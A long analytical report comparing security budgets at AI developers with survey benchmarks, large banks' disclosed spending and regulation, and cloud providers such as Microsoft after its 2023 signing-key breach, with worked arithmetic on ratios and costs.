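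Lost sales are a separate cost, and the table's figures are not an upper limit on them. Anthropic warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Its revenue averaged about $3.7 billion a month in the first nine months of 2026. If the new model raised sales by 10%, releasing it a month late would lose about $370 million in revenue, minus what Anthropic saved by not serving those customers. A month's delay in pre-training might delay the release by less than a month, because the company could make up some of the time in later stages of development.

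Amodei called six weeks "very substantial in a race" in which the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead. The lead shrinks by less if competitors stop as well, and OpenAI had paused its own training only weeks earlier. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but this is weak evidence that the delay did the company little harm. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason.

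### Whether these costs belong in a comparison

There is a good case for counting the computing power used for monitoring as security spending. A bank that runs software to watch its network pays for both the software and the servers, and ENISA's definition of security spending covers both. An AI developer that left out the chips its monitors run on would be omitting a type of cost that the bank includes. If a monitor also keeps models from harming others, the developer can only estimate how much of the monitor's cost counts as security.

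Companies in other sectors don't normally include the cost of delays in their security budgets. A bank loses fees when it holds back a payment app until testers have approved it, and a defense contractor may pay a new engineer for months before he has the clearance to do his job. If Anthropic included $1.5 billion for its delayed training run, it would seem to spend far more on security than a bank, but only because the bank leaves such losses out.

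Counting delays as security spending would also make companies that prepare late appear to spend more. Suppose two developers need the same protections, which cost $200 million. The first has them ready in time. The second starts late and has to hold back a training run for a month, which costs it another $300 million. With the delay included, the second developer appears to spend $500 million on security, two and a half times as much as the first.

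Leaving out delays can also mislead, because a developer that trains before its protections are ready can have the same budget as one that waits. In the essay, Amodei claimed that Anthropic had often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Zvi replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes accepts a near-term cost to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and at other times has little choice. A board could test such a claim by listing each delay beside the security budget, with the delay's length in weeks, its purpose and the share of computing it affected. Two AI developers could compare these lists. For a comparison with a bank, the board should use only the budgets, including the computing power for monitoring.

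## Security as a share of IT budgets and of revenue: what the surveys measure

Banks and AI developers are rarely the same size, so comparing their security budgets requires adjusting for size. Surveys usually divide security spending by the IT budget or by revenue. Some analysts divide it by the number of employees instead.

Security spending divided by IT spending gives the share of a company's technology budget that goes to protecting its technology. Security spending divided by revenue gives the share of sales spent on security, which a finance director can compare with the profit margin. Security spending per employee makes sense where most attacks come through staff laptops and accounts, because every new employee adds a laptop and an account to protect. It works badly for a company with few employees and very valuable files.

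### What the surveys found

IANS's *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025) gives mostly American figures from a survey of 587 security executives, conducted between April and August 2025. IANS is a cybersecurity research firm, and its partner in the survey, Artico Search, recruits security executives. The executives' companies spent a mean of 10.9% of the IT budget and 0.69% of revenue on security. A few companies with very high ratios can raise these means.

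The EU agency ENISA prefers the median, the middle value when answers are ranked. Philippou and colleagues reported that the median share of IT spending that went to security was 9% in 2024, based on telephone interviews with 1,080 organizations in sectors such as energy, banking, health and transport. Half of the organizations spent no more than €1.5 million on security that year. Security staff made up 10.6% of IT staff, the lowest share since the series began, mainly because IT teams had grown faster.

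The research firm Gartner reports much lower figures than ENISA. *NIS Investments 2024* (Drougkas, Komzaite and colleagues, 2024), the previous edition of ENISA's study, printed both sets of averages for 2023. EU organizations spent an average of 5.6% of their IT budgets on security according to Gartner, and 9.6% according to ENISA's survey. Security staff made up an average of 5.9% of IT staff according to Gartner, and 12.8% according to ENISA.

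RH-ISAC, the information-sharing body for retailers and hotels, runs a survey of those industries with IANS. RH-ISAC's *CISO Benchmark Report Finds AI Driving New Era of Cybersecurity Risk* reported that security budgets had risen from 0.57% to 0.75% of revenue, based on a survey of more than 200 security chiefs. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* reported that security took 5.8% of these companies' IT budgets.

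| Survey | Who answered | Spending year | Security over IT | Security over revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IANS and Artico | 587 security executives, 88% of them in the US | 2025 | 10.9% (mean) | 0.69% (mean) |
| ENISA | 1,080 organizations in critical sectors, all EU countries | 2024 | 9% (median) | none given |
| Gartner, EU | Organizations in EU countries except Cyprus | 2023 | 5.6% (mean) | none given |
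| Gartner, North America | North American organizations | 2023 | 6.7% (mean) | none given |
| RH-ISAC and IANS | More than 200 security chiefs in retail and hospitality | 2025 | 5.8% (average) | 0.75% (average) |

A company that spends 8% of its IT budget on security is below average by IANS's figures and well above average by Gartner's. Part of the gap may come from how the surveys treat large organizations. In ENISA's 2023 data, average IT spending was €98.5 million and average security spending was €6.7 million, so the organizations together spent 6.8% of their IT money on security. ENISA's 9.6% average is higher because it weights every organization equally, and small organizations tend to have higher ratios. If Gartner's data lean towards large organizations, or if Gartner weights organizations by size, that would explain most of its gap with ENISA.

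### Differences between small and large companies, and between sectors

Small companies spend proportionally more on security because some security costs hardly depend on size. A company with 100 employees and one with 10,000 both need someone to watch for intrusions at night. Drougkas and colleagues gave this explanation for security's higher share of IT spending at small and medium-sized organizations.

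Security budgets also seem to shrink as a share of revenue as companies grow. Jones (2026), in *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending*, reported that budgets in the next IANS survey ranged from about $1 million at companies with revenue of up to $100 million to more than $30 million at companies with revenue above $10 billion. These budgets equal 1% of revenue at $100 million and 0.3% at $10 billion. At the 2025 average of 0.69%, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend $69 million, more than double the $30 million in the later survey. Only 15% of the companies in the 2025 survey had revenue above $10 billion, while 46% had $1 billion or less, so the average mostly describes companies far smaller than a large bank or a leading AI developer.

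Sector makes a difference too, though sometimes in an unexpected direction. European banks had the largest security budgets in ENISA's 2023 data, with a median of €4 million:

| Sector (EU, 2023) | Median IT spending | Median security spending | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | €53 million | €4.0 million | 7.5% |
| Energy | €35 million | €2.5 million | 7.1% |
| Public administration | €18 million | €2.0 million | 11.1% |

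The last column is only a rough guide, because the bank with the median IT budget may not be the one with the median security budget. Still, the column suggests that banks spend more on security than public bodies do, but devote a smaller share of their IT budgets to it. A high ratio can simply mean that a company has little IT. Wastewater companies, for example, had one of the five highest ratios in the survey but some of the smallest security budgets.

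### How the ratios are linked

For any single company:

security ÷ revenue = (security ÷ IT) × (IT ÷ revenue)

Security's share of IT spending can fall without any company cutting its security budget. In IANS's surveys, security averaged 11.9% of IT spending in 2024 and 10.9% in 2025, but 0.69% of revenue in both years. These averages imply that IT spending rose from about 5.8% of revenue to about 6.3%. IANS attributed the drop in security's share to a recovery in IT spending, driven by AI and cloud infrastructure.

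Multiplying IT's share of revenue by security's share of the IT budget gives security's exact share of revenue for a single company, but only an approximation when the inputs are survey averages. Suppose one company spends 2% of revenue on IT and 5% of its IT budget on security, which makes security 0.1% of revenue. Another spends 10% of revenue on IT and 15% of its IT budget on security, which makes security 1.5% of revenue. On average, the two companies spend 6% of revenue on IT and 10% of their IT budgets on security. Multiplying these averages gives 0.6%, but the companies spend an average of 0.8% of revenue on security.

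The mismatch is much larger in the retail survey. IT took 3.9% of revenue and security took 5.8% of the IT budget, which puts security at 0.23% of revenue, less than a third of the 0.75% that RH-ISAC reported. A few unusual companies might explain some of the gap, but it seems more likely that different companies answered different questions, as IANS allows in its own survey when respondents lack the information. The rise from 0.57% to 0.75% is also hard to accept, because it is an increase of almost a third in one year, while Help Net Security describes budgets growing "in small steps".

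The link between the ratios matters most for a company that rents a lot of computing power. The table compares two invented companies with the same revenue and security budget. The first is close to the IANS averages.

| | Ordinary company | Company that rents computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Employees | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| IT other than rented computing power | $63 million | $63 million |
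| Rented computing power | none | $600 million |
| Security spending | $6.9 million | $6.9 million |
| IT over revenue | 6.3% | 66.3% |
| Security over IT | 11% | 1% |
| Security over revenue | 0.69% | 0.69% |
| Security per employee | $1,725 | $6,900 |

The second company's security spending looks average as a share of revenue, very low as a share of its IT budget and high per employee. To reach the 10.9% of IT budget that IANS reported, it would have to raise security spending to about $72 million, or 7.2% of revenue. If its computing bill then doubled, it would need roughly another $65 million to stay at 10.9%, even if the new chips ran in the same protected halls and processed the same files.

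Treating the rented chips as a cost of production rather than as IT would bring the ratio back to 11%. The wording of the surveys doesn't make clear which treatment is correct. ENISA asks for an IT budget that includes hardware and outsourcing, which, read literally, would include the chips. The 170 digital infrastructure organizations in its 2025 sample, which include cloud and data center companies, had to decide how to classify similar spending, and two similar companies could easily have decided differently.

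### Problems with definitions and samples

Companies also disagree about what belongs in the security budget. IANS collects budget data in eight categories, the largest of which are staff (39%), software (29%) and outsourcing (12%). No category is specifically for guards or buildings, so the IANS ratios are closer to the narrow count of security spending than to the wide one.

Steve Martano, a partner at Artico, says in the IANS report that most security chiefs weren't in charge of identity programs (the systems that decide who can log in to what) five years earlier, but nearly all are now. If a company with a $100 million IT budget moves a $2 million identity system from general IT into a $9 million security budget, security's share of the IT budget rises from 9% to 11% with no change in protection. Transfers like this could account for part of the rise from 8.6% in 2020 to 11.9% in 2024.

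Some companies include security in the IT budget and others fund it separately. If a company spends $10 million on security and $90 million on other IT, security equals 10% of the IT budget when it is included and 11.1% when it is funded separately.

Philippou and colleagues warn that a survey's results may change over time because its sample changed. This probably happened in 2023, when ENISA's median rose from 7.1% to 9%. The survey had just added several sectors to match a new EU law, and three of the five sectors with the highest ratios were new. ENISA also interviewed 50 organizations in every country for that edition, so Malta counted as much as Germany.

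Both surveys are voluntary. IANS starts with the previous year's respondents and recruits more from other groups of security chiefs, so a company without a security chief is unlikely to appear. IANS offers participants only a free copy of the results. ENISA surveys organizations that it can reach and that are willing to answer, and those that neglect security may be less willing. Both effects would push the averages up.

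### Surveys by companies that sell security

Exabeam (2026), which sells software for security teams, surveyed 750 IT decision-makers in 12 countries and announced that 95% of organizations were increasing their cybersecurity budgets in 2026, with 74% seeing double-digit growth. In an IANS survey that year, 55% of 500 respondents had kept their budgets flat or cut them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline*, so at most 45% had increased them. Exabeam surveyed only organizations with at least 500 employees, and planned increases don't always happen, but these differences would have to be very large to explain the gap between the two surveys.

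Companies that sell security also propose spending targets. In Financial Express' *Firms brace for wider AI cyber risks, likely to raise spending*, industry executives argued that Indian companies may need to raise security to 15–20% of IT budgets, from a benchmark of 8–10%. The article quotes managers from the security companies Sophos and Securonix, among others. The executives may be right about the threat, but the article gives no calculation of what the extra money would buy or which attacks it would stop.

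IANS says that no third party paid for or influenced its survey, which makes it more credible than a security vendor's. But IANS has its own interests. It advises security chiefs, Artico finds them jobs, and the report recommends using its benchmarks to support budget requests.

If companies follow that advice, the average can rise without any change in the threat and without any company working out how much protection it needs. If five companies spend 6%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 14% of their IT budgets on security, the average is 10%. If the two below average then raise their spending to 10%, the average becomes 11.2%. Three companies are now below average and have a reason to ask for more.

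### Why an average budget may not be enough

Several survey results suggest that security budgets reflect what teams can get rather than what they think they need. Only 11% of the security chiefs in the 2025 IANS survey considered their teams adequately staffed. In ENISA's 2024 survey, 14% of all organizations and 34% of smaller ones said they would not be able to ask for the extra money they needed to comply with the new EU law.

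Ownership and financial results mattered most for budget growth in the 2026 IANS survey. Infosecurity Magazine reported that 71% of venture-backed companies increased their security budgets, compared with 52% of listed companies. Those increases were often above 10%, which would help explain why overall spending grew by 5%, according to Jones, while the typical budget stayed flat.

Most of these companies also plan for different attackers than an AI developer guarding its weights does. In ENISA's 2025 survey, 55% of respondents named ransomware as one of the threats that concerned them most for the coming year, more than named any other threat, and 70% gave regulation as one of their main reasons for investing. A budget that satisfies a regulator and pays for recovery from ransomware may be sensible for a hospital, but it isn't designed to protect model weights. If every company in a survey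 is preparing for criminals, a board can learn little from even the highest ratio about what it would cost to stop a state.

### Whether higher ratios go with fewer breaches

The ratios would be more useful if companies with higher ratios suffered fewer breaches. ENISA's data allow an indirect check because they cover security practices as well as spending, but the results offer little support for such a link.

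Among companies that manage IT for others, a high ratio of security to IT spending did not guarantee regular security testing or prompt repairs. The sector had one of the five highest ratios in 2023. In the 2025 survey, however, 43% of these companies had not tested their security in the past year, compared with 30% of all organizations, and 45% took more than three months to fix critical flaws in critical systems, compared with 28% overall. The two surveys had different respondents, and some companies may have raised or cut their budgets in between.

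Similarly, the sectors that the new law added spent a larger share of their IT budgets on security in 2023 than those already under the old law, yet rated their ability to detect and respond to attacks lower, at 6.3 against 7.1. They also rated themselves lower on managing risk and protecting their networks. Smaller organizations, which had higher spending ratios, felt less prepared than large ones for every type of attack in the 2025 survey. These ratings are opinions, and a company that knows little about security may rate itself too highly. The new sectors may also have been spending more because they had to catch up.

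Gartner came closer to the question in a 2023 survey of more than 370 organizations about attacks that arrive through suppliers, which Drougkas and colleagues summarize. Between 2021 and 2023, 65% of the organizations had increased their spending on this risk, and nearly 45% still reported more business interruptions from incidents at suppliers. This sounds like evidence that the money was wasted, but the two percentages are compatible with opposite conclusions:

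| Organizations with more interruptions | If spending helped | If spending didn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Among the 65% that spent more | 10 of 65 (15%) | 45 of 65 (69%) |
| Among the 35% that didn't | 35 of 35 (100%) | 0 of 35 (0%) |
| Total | 45% | 45% |

Both columns are extreme cases, and the truth must lie between them. To show where, Gartner would have to report interruptions separately for organizations that spent more and those that didn't.

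IANS (2026) also surveyed 113 security chiefs about what makes them confident about AI risks. Those with mature programs for securing AI rated their present risk at 3.7 out of 10, while those with immature programs rated it at 7.8. Chiefs who were optimistic about the next two years tended to have clear responsibility for AI and a capable team, and IANS found that additional spending did not set them apart. The survey measured confidence and has no breach data. In its press release, IANS reports that 41% of the optimists but only 9% of the pessimists had understaffed teams, and calls this a gap of 38 points. The gap is 32 points, and the percentages contradict the release's conclusion about staffing, so at least one of them is probably wrong.

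Even a survey that matched each company's ratio with its breaches could mislead. Companies often spend more after a breach, so high spending can appear alongside breaches it didn't cause. Better monitoring also finds intrusions that a company with less to spend would miss. Companies with valuable secrets attract more capable attackers and have good reason to spend more. A convincing study would record budgets first, follow the same companies for several years, and compare those of similar size that face similar attackers. The theft of model weights would be harder to study, because a company that never discovered the copying would count as a success.

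## Large banks: security spending under supervision

Most companies in the surveys are far smaller than a leading AI developer. The largest American banks are closer in size, and JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America have both stated what they spend on security. Government supervisors inspect banks' security and can order improvements, so banks' security budgets partly reflect what supervisors demand.

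### What the banks have stated

JPMorganChase's best-known figure for cybersecurity spending, "nearly $600 million a year", comes from chief executive Jamie Dimon's shareholder letter on the bank's 2018 results. Dimon also counted more than 3,000 employees "deployed to this mission in some way". The bank's revenue that year was $111.5 billion, according to SecurityWeek's *With $600 Million Cybersecurity Budget, JPMorgan Chief Endorses AI and Cloud*. McKinsey's *The modern CISO*, an interview with the bank's security chief at the time, put its workforce at more than 250,000.

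Bank of America's figure is more recent. The bank spends around $1 billion a year on cybersecurity, according to Banking Exchange's report from its November 2025 investor day, *Bank of America to Invest $4bn in Digital Transformation*. In 2025 it had revenue of $113.1 billion, spent nearly $13 billion on technology and employed more than 213,000 people, according to *A letter to shareholders from Chair and CEO Brian Moynihan* (Moynihan, 2026).

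| | JPMorgan Chase, 2018 | Bank of America, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security spending | nearly $600 million | around $1 billion |
| Security over revenue | 0.54% | 0.88% |
| Security over technology spending | not calculated | 7.7% |
| Security spending per employee | about $2,400 | about $4,700 |
| Employees working on security | more than 3,000 "in some way" | not stated |
| Share of all employees | about 1.2% | not stated |

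Bank of America spends a larger share of its revenue on security than the 0.69% average in the IANS survey, but a smaller share of its technology budget than the 10.9% average. Both are true because its technology budget is about 11.5% of revenue, compared with the roughly 6.3% implied by the IANS averages.

The $1 billion figure is suspiciously stable. According to Retail Banker International, Moynihan told CNBC in mid-2021 that the bank's spending had risen from $300–400 million a year when he became chief executive to "over a billion now". The true amount has probably changed since then, with "a billion" serving as a convenient round number. If spending did stay at $1 billion until late 2025, inflation reduced what it could buy. At $1.2 billion, security would be 9.2% of technology spending instead of 7.7%.

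Newer figures for JPMorgan's revenue and technology spending are easier to find than a newer figure for its security spending. Dimon's *Chairman and CEO Letter to Shareholders* (2026) reports revenue of $185.6 billion for 2025, and EMARKETER's *Dimon frames AI as a core strategic priority for JPMorgan* gives technology spending of $18 billion for the same year. If security spending had grown in step with revenue since 2018, it would have reached about $1 billion, or 5.5% of technology spending, but this is only an extrapolation. When analysts asked Dimon about AI and cyberattacks in April 2026, he said the bank spends a lot of money and has leading experts but gave no amount, according to Banker.bg's *Джейми Даймън казва, че моделът Mythos на Anthropic разкрива „много повече уязвимости* (2026).

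JPMorgan's staff numbers, like Anthropic's "security-adjacent" 8%, depend on who is counted. The letter's 3,000 included everyone who contributed "in some way", while a company-sponsored article by Built In NYC (2023) counted nearly 2,500 people in one team, cybersecurity and technology controls. The lower number therefore doesn't necessarily mean that JPMorgan cut staff. If JPMorgan had spent 39% of its $600 million on staff, the average share in the IANS survey, 3,000 full-time employees would have cost only $78,000 each. Many of the 3,000 were probably part-time contributors or worked in countries with lower pay.

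Even if counted carefully, security's share of a bank's workforce would be a poor benchmark for an AI developer. JPMorgan has more than 5,000 branches, whose cashiers lower the percentage. Security staff made up 8% of Anthropic's workforce in 2024, more than six times JPMorgan's 1.2%, but that was at most about 75 people.

The table can't include comparable figures for Citigroup and the large European banks because banks, like other listed companies, don't have to disclose their security budgets. Outsiders learn a figure only when an executive chooses to mention one. ENISA reports a median of €4 million for European banks in 2023, but a bank that spends that much on security is much smaller than Bank of America, so the median doesn't indicate what the large banks spend.

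### How rules turn into budgets

In the United States, the federal banking agencies have applied common information security standards since 2001. The standards require each bank to have a written security program suited to its size and complexity, but they do not specify how much to spend. The board must approve and oversee the program, and management must assess the risks, test the main controls, supervise suppliers and report to the board at least once a year.

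The pressure to spend comes from examinations. Supervisors examine most large banks every year and assign teams to the biggest ones year-round. If examiners find that a bank takes too long to fix software flaws, for example, they can make the finding a "matter requiring attention", which management must answer with a plan and a deadline. The bank then hires people or buys software to meet the deadline. The pressure depends on how demanding supervisors are. In October 2025, two of the federal agencies proposed reserving such findings mainly for problems that could materially harm a bank's finances, which might exclude some security weaknesses.

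In 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined Citigroup's main bank $400 million over weak risk management, data and internal controls, and ordered it to correct them. In 2024 the OCC and the Federal Reserve imposed about $136 million more in fines for slow progress, and the OCC required the bank to keep reviewing whether it had put enough resources into the work. The case covered much more than cybersecurity, but a bank in this position can't easily cut the budget for repairs until its supervisors are satisfied.

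New York State's Part 500 rule is more specific. It requires a chief information security officer, yearly penetration tests (in which testers try to break in), multifactor authentication, and a yearly compliance statement signed by the chief executive and the security chief. Larger companies also need independent audits and software that monitors individual machines for intruders. The rule covers companies licensed by the state, so it applies to some JPMorgan and Citigroup affiliates but not to their main banks, which have federal charters.

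The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and other financial companies since January 2025. It covers outages as well as attacks, and the most demanding exercise it requires is a threat-led penetration test. Institutions selected by their supervisors must normally take one at least every three years.

A large European bank would go through the test as follows. Its supervisor notifies it, and a small control team inside the bank prepares the exercise without telling the defenders. An outside intelligence company works out who would plausibly attack this bank and how. Outside testers then spend at least 12 weeks attacking the bank's live systems with those methods. Afterwards the attackers and defenders go through what happened together, and the bank gives its supervisor a plan for fixing the weaknesses. With invented prices, the costs might look like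 this:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Outside attackers | 3 people for 60 working days at €2,000 a day | €360,000 |
| Outside threat intelligence | 2 people for 30 working days at €2,000 a day | €120,000 |
| Control team | 4 employees for a quarter of a year each, at €150,000 a year | €150,000 |
| Defenders' review | 10 employees for 10 days at €700 a day | €70,000 |
| Repairs | 20 weaknesses at €100,000 each | €2,000,000 |
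| Total | | €2,700,000 |

Repairs account for almost three quarters of the total. Spread over three years, the whole exercise costs €900,000 a year, roughly a thousandth of what Bank of America spends on security, so such tests alone can't explain a large bank's budget. Most of the money must go to daily work such as monitoring, managing access and fixing flaws, some of which the bank would do without any rule. TechTarget's *JPMorgan Chase CISO explains why he's an 'AI optimist'* notes that JPMorgan's security chief also has to keep the bank in compliance in more than 60 countries, so each new rule adds paperwork even where it requires controls the bank already has.

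### Whether any rule sets a ratio

Part 500, DORA and the American standards all let each bank decide how much to spend on security. Part 500 requires the board to confirm that management has allocated "sufficient resources" to security, and DORA requires the board to set and regularly review an "appropriate budget". A director who approves a budget that later proves too small has to explain that decision to a supervisor, which is probably a stronger incentive to spend enough than a survey benchmark.

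From 2011, South Korea's financial regulator told institutions to have at least 5% of their employees in IT and 5% of their IT staff in security, and to spend 7% of their IT budget on security. Institutions that fell short had to disclose why. The ratios lapsed at the start of 2020. Bank of America's 7.7% would have met the spending target, though a bank could also have met it by moving an identity system into the security budget.

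Regulation doesn't account for all the growth in security spending either. Bank of America's roughly tripled between 2010 and 2021, while the main American standards hardly changed and DORA did not yet exist. Fortune (2014) reported that JPMorgan planned to double its $250 million security budget after hackers broke in that year.

### What changed in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of flaws in software that companies use. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of large banks to discuss the risk. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs were testing the model by mid-April, according to Banker.bg, though Goldman's chief executive declined to give details. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts that AI might eventually help defenders but had so far made their work harder. He also stressed basic measures, such as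 protecting networks and changing passwords.

Jamie Dimon's public statements grew more alarmed over the year. He had long named geopolitics as the greatest risk to the world economy, but at the end of April he named "cyber" first (Pringle, *For years, the risk Jamie Dimon was most concerned about was geopolitics*, 2026). By October he was telling Bloomberg that risks from AI "went up 10-fold after Mythos" (The Business Times, *‘Legitimate concern’*, 2026). He didn't explain how he arrived at the number, and it doesn't imply that banks need ten times the security budget.

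JPMorgan has banned outside AI agents from operating in its systems, and its own AI platform supports 1,000 business applications (Holland, 2026, *JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs underscore security in AI plans*). The ban itself costs little, but employees lose any time those agents would have saved them, much as researchers at AI developers lose time to access limits.

Repairs are probably the larger cost. JPMorganChase's *200 days into the frontier* (2026) argues that AI has greatly sped up the discovery of flaws, but that fixing them has not kept pace. It advises companies to replace outdated technology and fund the necessary changes. Suppose a bank finds 1,000 serious flaws a month and fixes all of them. If AI triples the number found and the bank fixes 50% more, 1,500 flaws are left over each month, and the backlog reaches 18,000 after a year. Much of the extra work falls to the engineers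 who maintain each application, and a narrow count of security spending would leave out their time.

Technology budgets don't yet show how much banks are paying for this. JPMorgan's plan to raise technology spending by 10% to $19.8 billion dates from February 2026, two months before Mythos was announced, so the plan can't have been a response to Mythos. In July, Bank of America (2026) put its technology spending at about $14 billion a year, up from $13 billion in 2025, but didn't say how much of the increase was for security.

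Existing rules already oblige banks to react, even though Bessent's meeting created no new legal duty. The American standards require a bank to adjust its program when technology or threats change, and Part 500 requires a new risk assessment when a change in technology materially alters the risk. In October 2024, New York's regulator published guidance that explained how existing duties applied to AI-related attacks and added no new ones. Examiners can therefore ask a bank what it has done about AI-discovered flaws without waiting for another rule.

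### What banks can recover and what they can't

A bank mainly guards against fraud and outages, and it can often undo part of the damage. In February 2016 hackers used the Bangladeshi central bank's access to the SWIFT payment network to order transfers of nearly $1 billion from its account in New York. Most of the orders failed, but about $81 million reached the Philippines, and the bank recovered only some of it. Banks can measure these losses and insure against some of them. In its letter for 2018, JPMorgan said it expected new fraud-detection software to bring in about $150 million a year in benefits, which it could compare with the software's cost. An AI developer has no record of past thefts of model weights on which to base such an estimate.

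Banks also have to hold capital against losses. In the same letter, Dimon complained that rules on operational risk, which includes risks such as lawsuits and processing errors, tied up more than $40 billion of JPMorgan's equity. If shareholders expect a 10% return, that equity costs them $4 billion a year, nearly seven times the bank's security spending. Very little of it was held because of hackers, and Dimon mostly blamed old mortgage business. The capital would still help the bank survive a large theft of money, whereas no amount of capital would make an AI developer's stolen model secret again.

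Like AI developers, banks can suffer irreversible losses and attacks by states. Neither can undo the theft of customer data. Restoring a failed bank from backups is also uncertain. Dimon recalled at a technology conference that failsafe systems had let him down "almost every time", according to Constellation Research's *JPMorgan Chase's Dimon on AI, data, cybersecurity and managing tech shifts*. American prosecutors blamed North Korean hackers for the Bangladesh theft, and Infosecurity Magazine's *JPMorgan’s CISO on Overcoming Surging Threats and Regulatory Hurdles in Finance* lists states among those who target banks because an attack could disrupt the world economy.

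A bank's security budget is a reasonable guide to what an AI developer should spend on customer accounts, payments and keeping its service running. It is a weak guide to spending on model weights, because part of a bank's budget pays for recovery, which doesn't prevent or undo copying.

### Security duties in AI law

AI developers have legal duties to protect their models too, but the laws say less about what protection requires and who checks it.

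The EU's AI Act requires only "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice adds some detail. A company that signs it must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state, and must consider any other attackers it expects to face. The code leaves room for judgment about how far a developer should prepare for targeted operations by the most capable states, and that choice affects the budget more than any other.

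California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. The law sets no minimum level of protection, and companies may leave details out of the published version to protect trade secrets or their own security.

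| Rule | Deadline for reporting an attack | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| US federal banking rules | 36 hours after the bank determines that the incident is serious | Regular examinations |
| New York's Part 500 | 72 hours | Examinations and a signed yearly statement |
| DORA | 4 hours after classing the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after discovery | Supervision, with threat-led tests for selected institutions |
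| EU AI Act, for companies that signed the code | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Commission can demand documents and evaluate models |
| SB 53 | 15 days, if the theft of weights has led to death or injury | Attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation |

The condition in the last row leaves a large reporting gap. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and used them quietly without hurting anyone, the theft by itself would not be a reportable incident under SB 53. A bank that discovered an equally serious intrusion would generally have to tell its supervisor within days, even if it had lost no money.

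Neither AI law requires anything like DORA's threat-led test, in which a supervisor orders the test and sees the repair plan. A developer could run one voluntarily by giving outside attackers 12 weeks to try to copy a dummy file the size of its weights out of its live systems. At the prices assumed for the bank, the attackers and the threat intelligence they use would cost €480,000. If the attackers succeeded, the repairs could cost far more, and without a supervisor the developer's management would decide whether to pay for them.

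## Cloud and platform companies: Microsoft, Google and Amazon

Microsoft, Google and Amazon are hyperscalers, companies that run cloud data centers on the largest scale. They are a closer comparison for AI developers than banks are, because foreign intelligence services attack them to steal secrets and because AI developers rent much of their computing power from them. Like banks, they don't have to disclose a security budget. Microsoft began to describe its security effort in numbers after hackers stole one of its most sensitive secrets.

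### The stolen signing key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group with ties to China read email at 22 organizations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reconstructs the attack. The Board was a US government panel that could recommend fixes but, unlike a bank supervisor, could not order them.

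A user's software opens a cloud mailbox by presenting a token, a small piece of data that proves who the user is. Microsoft signs each token with a secret key, and its mail servers check the signature. The hackers had obtained a key created in 2016, so they could forge tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a software flaw made the servers accept it for business and government accounts too. The key and the flaw together let them enter essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

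Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. It was replacing consumer keys by hand at the time, but stopped that year after a major outage linked to the process. No alarm warned staff that an old key was still active. The State Department discovered the intrusion using logs that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive license. Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the hackers got the key, but still didn't know which was right when the Board finished its review in March 2024.

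When Microsoft revoked the key in late June, the hackers lost their access and went back to phishing. A developer has no comparable remedy after its model weights are stolen.

The Board concluded that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate" and that the company had "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management". It didn't say how much Microsoft had spent or should have spent. Other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. Google records many of its tokens when it issues them, so a forged one has no matching record. Amazon Web Services signs each request so that the signature authorizes only that action. Google had rebuilt its sign-in systems after a 2009 attack by a group linked to the 2023 hackers. A customer could not have learned which company had done this work from a ratio of security spending to revenue.

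### What "34,000 engineers" means

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative on November 2, 2023 (Microsoft, 2023). The company expanded the program in January 2024, after Russia's foreign intelligence service had broken into its systems, and again after the Board's report. Microsoft's president put the effort at "the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers" in his written testimony to Congress, *Microsoft’s work to strengthen cybersecurity protection* (Smith, 2024).

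Microsoft has since described this number in different ways. In September 2024, *Securing our future* (2024) repeated that the company had dedicated the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers since the program began. The April 2025 update, *Securing our future* (2025), changed this to 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. By November, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) put the number at 35,000 "working full time on security". The blog post that introduced the July 2026 report gave no such figure.

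By the April wording, 34,000 engineers working for 11 months comes to 374,000 engineer-months, or about 31,000 engineer-years. Microsoft counted from the program's start, about seventeen and a half months earlier, which would mean an average of roughly 21,400 engineers at a time. But the company reorganized the program in May 2024, about 11 months before the April statement, so it may have meant that 34,000 engineers worked on it continuously from then on. The November wording fits this second reading better.

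The table shows what the cost would be under each reading. It assumes a workforce of 228,000, about Microsoft's size in mid-2024. The yearly cost per engineer is either $200,000, since many engineers work outside the United States, or the $320,000 used for the invented company. The table also includes the security jobs that Smith listed separately, which were 1,600 engineers added in one financial year and 800 positions planned for the next.

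| | Full-time equivalents | Share of workforce | Yearly cost at $200,000 each | Yearly cost at $320,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34,000 engineers working continuously | 34,000 | 15% | $6.8 billion | $10.9 billion |
| The same 11 months of work spread over the whole program | 21,400 | 9% | $4.3 billion | $6.8 billion |
| New security jobs only | 2,400 | 1% | $480 million | $770 million |

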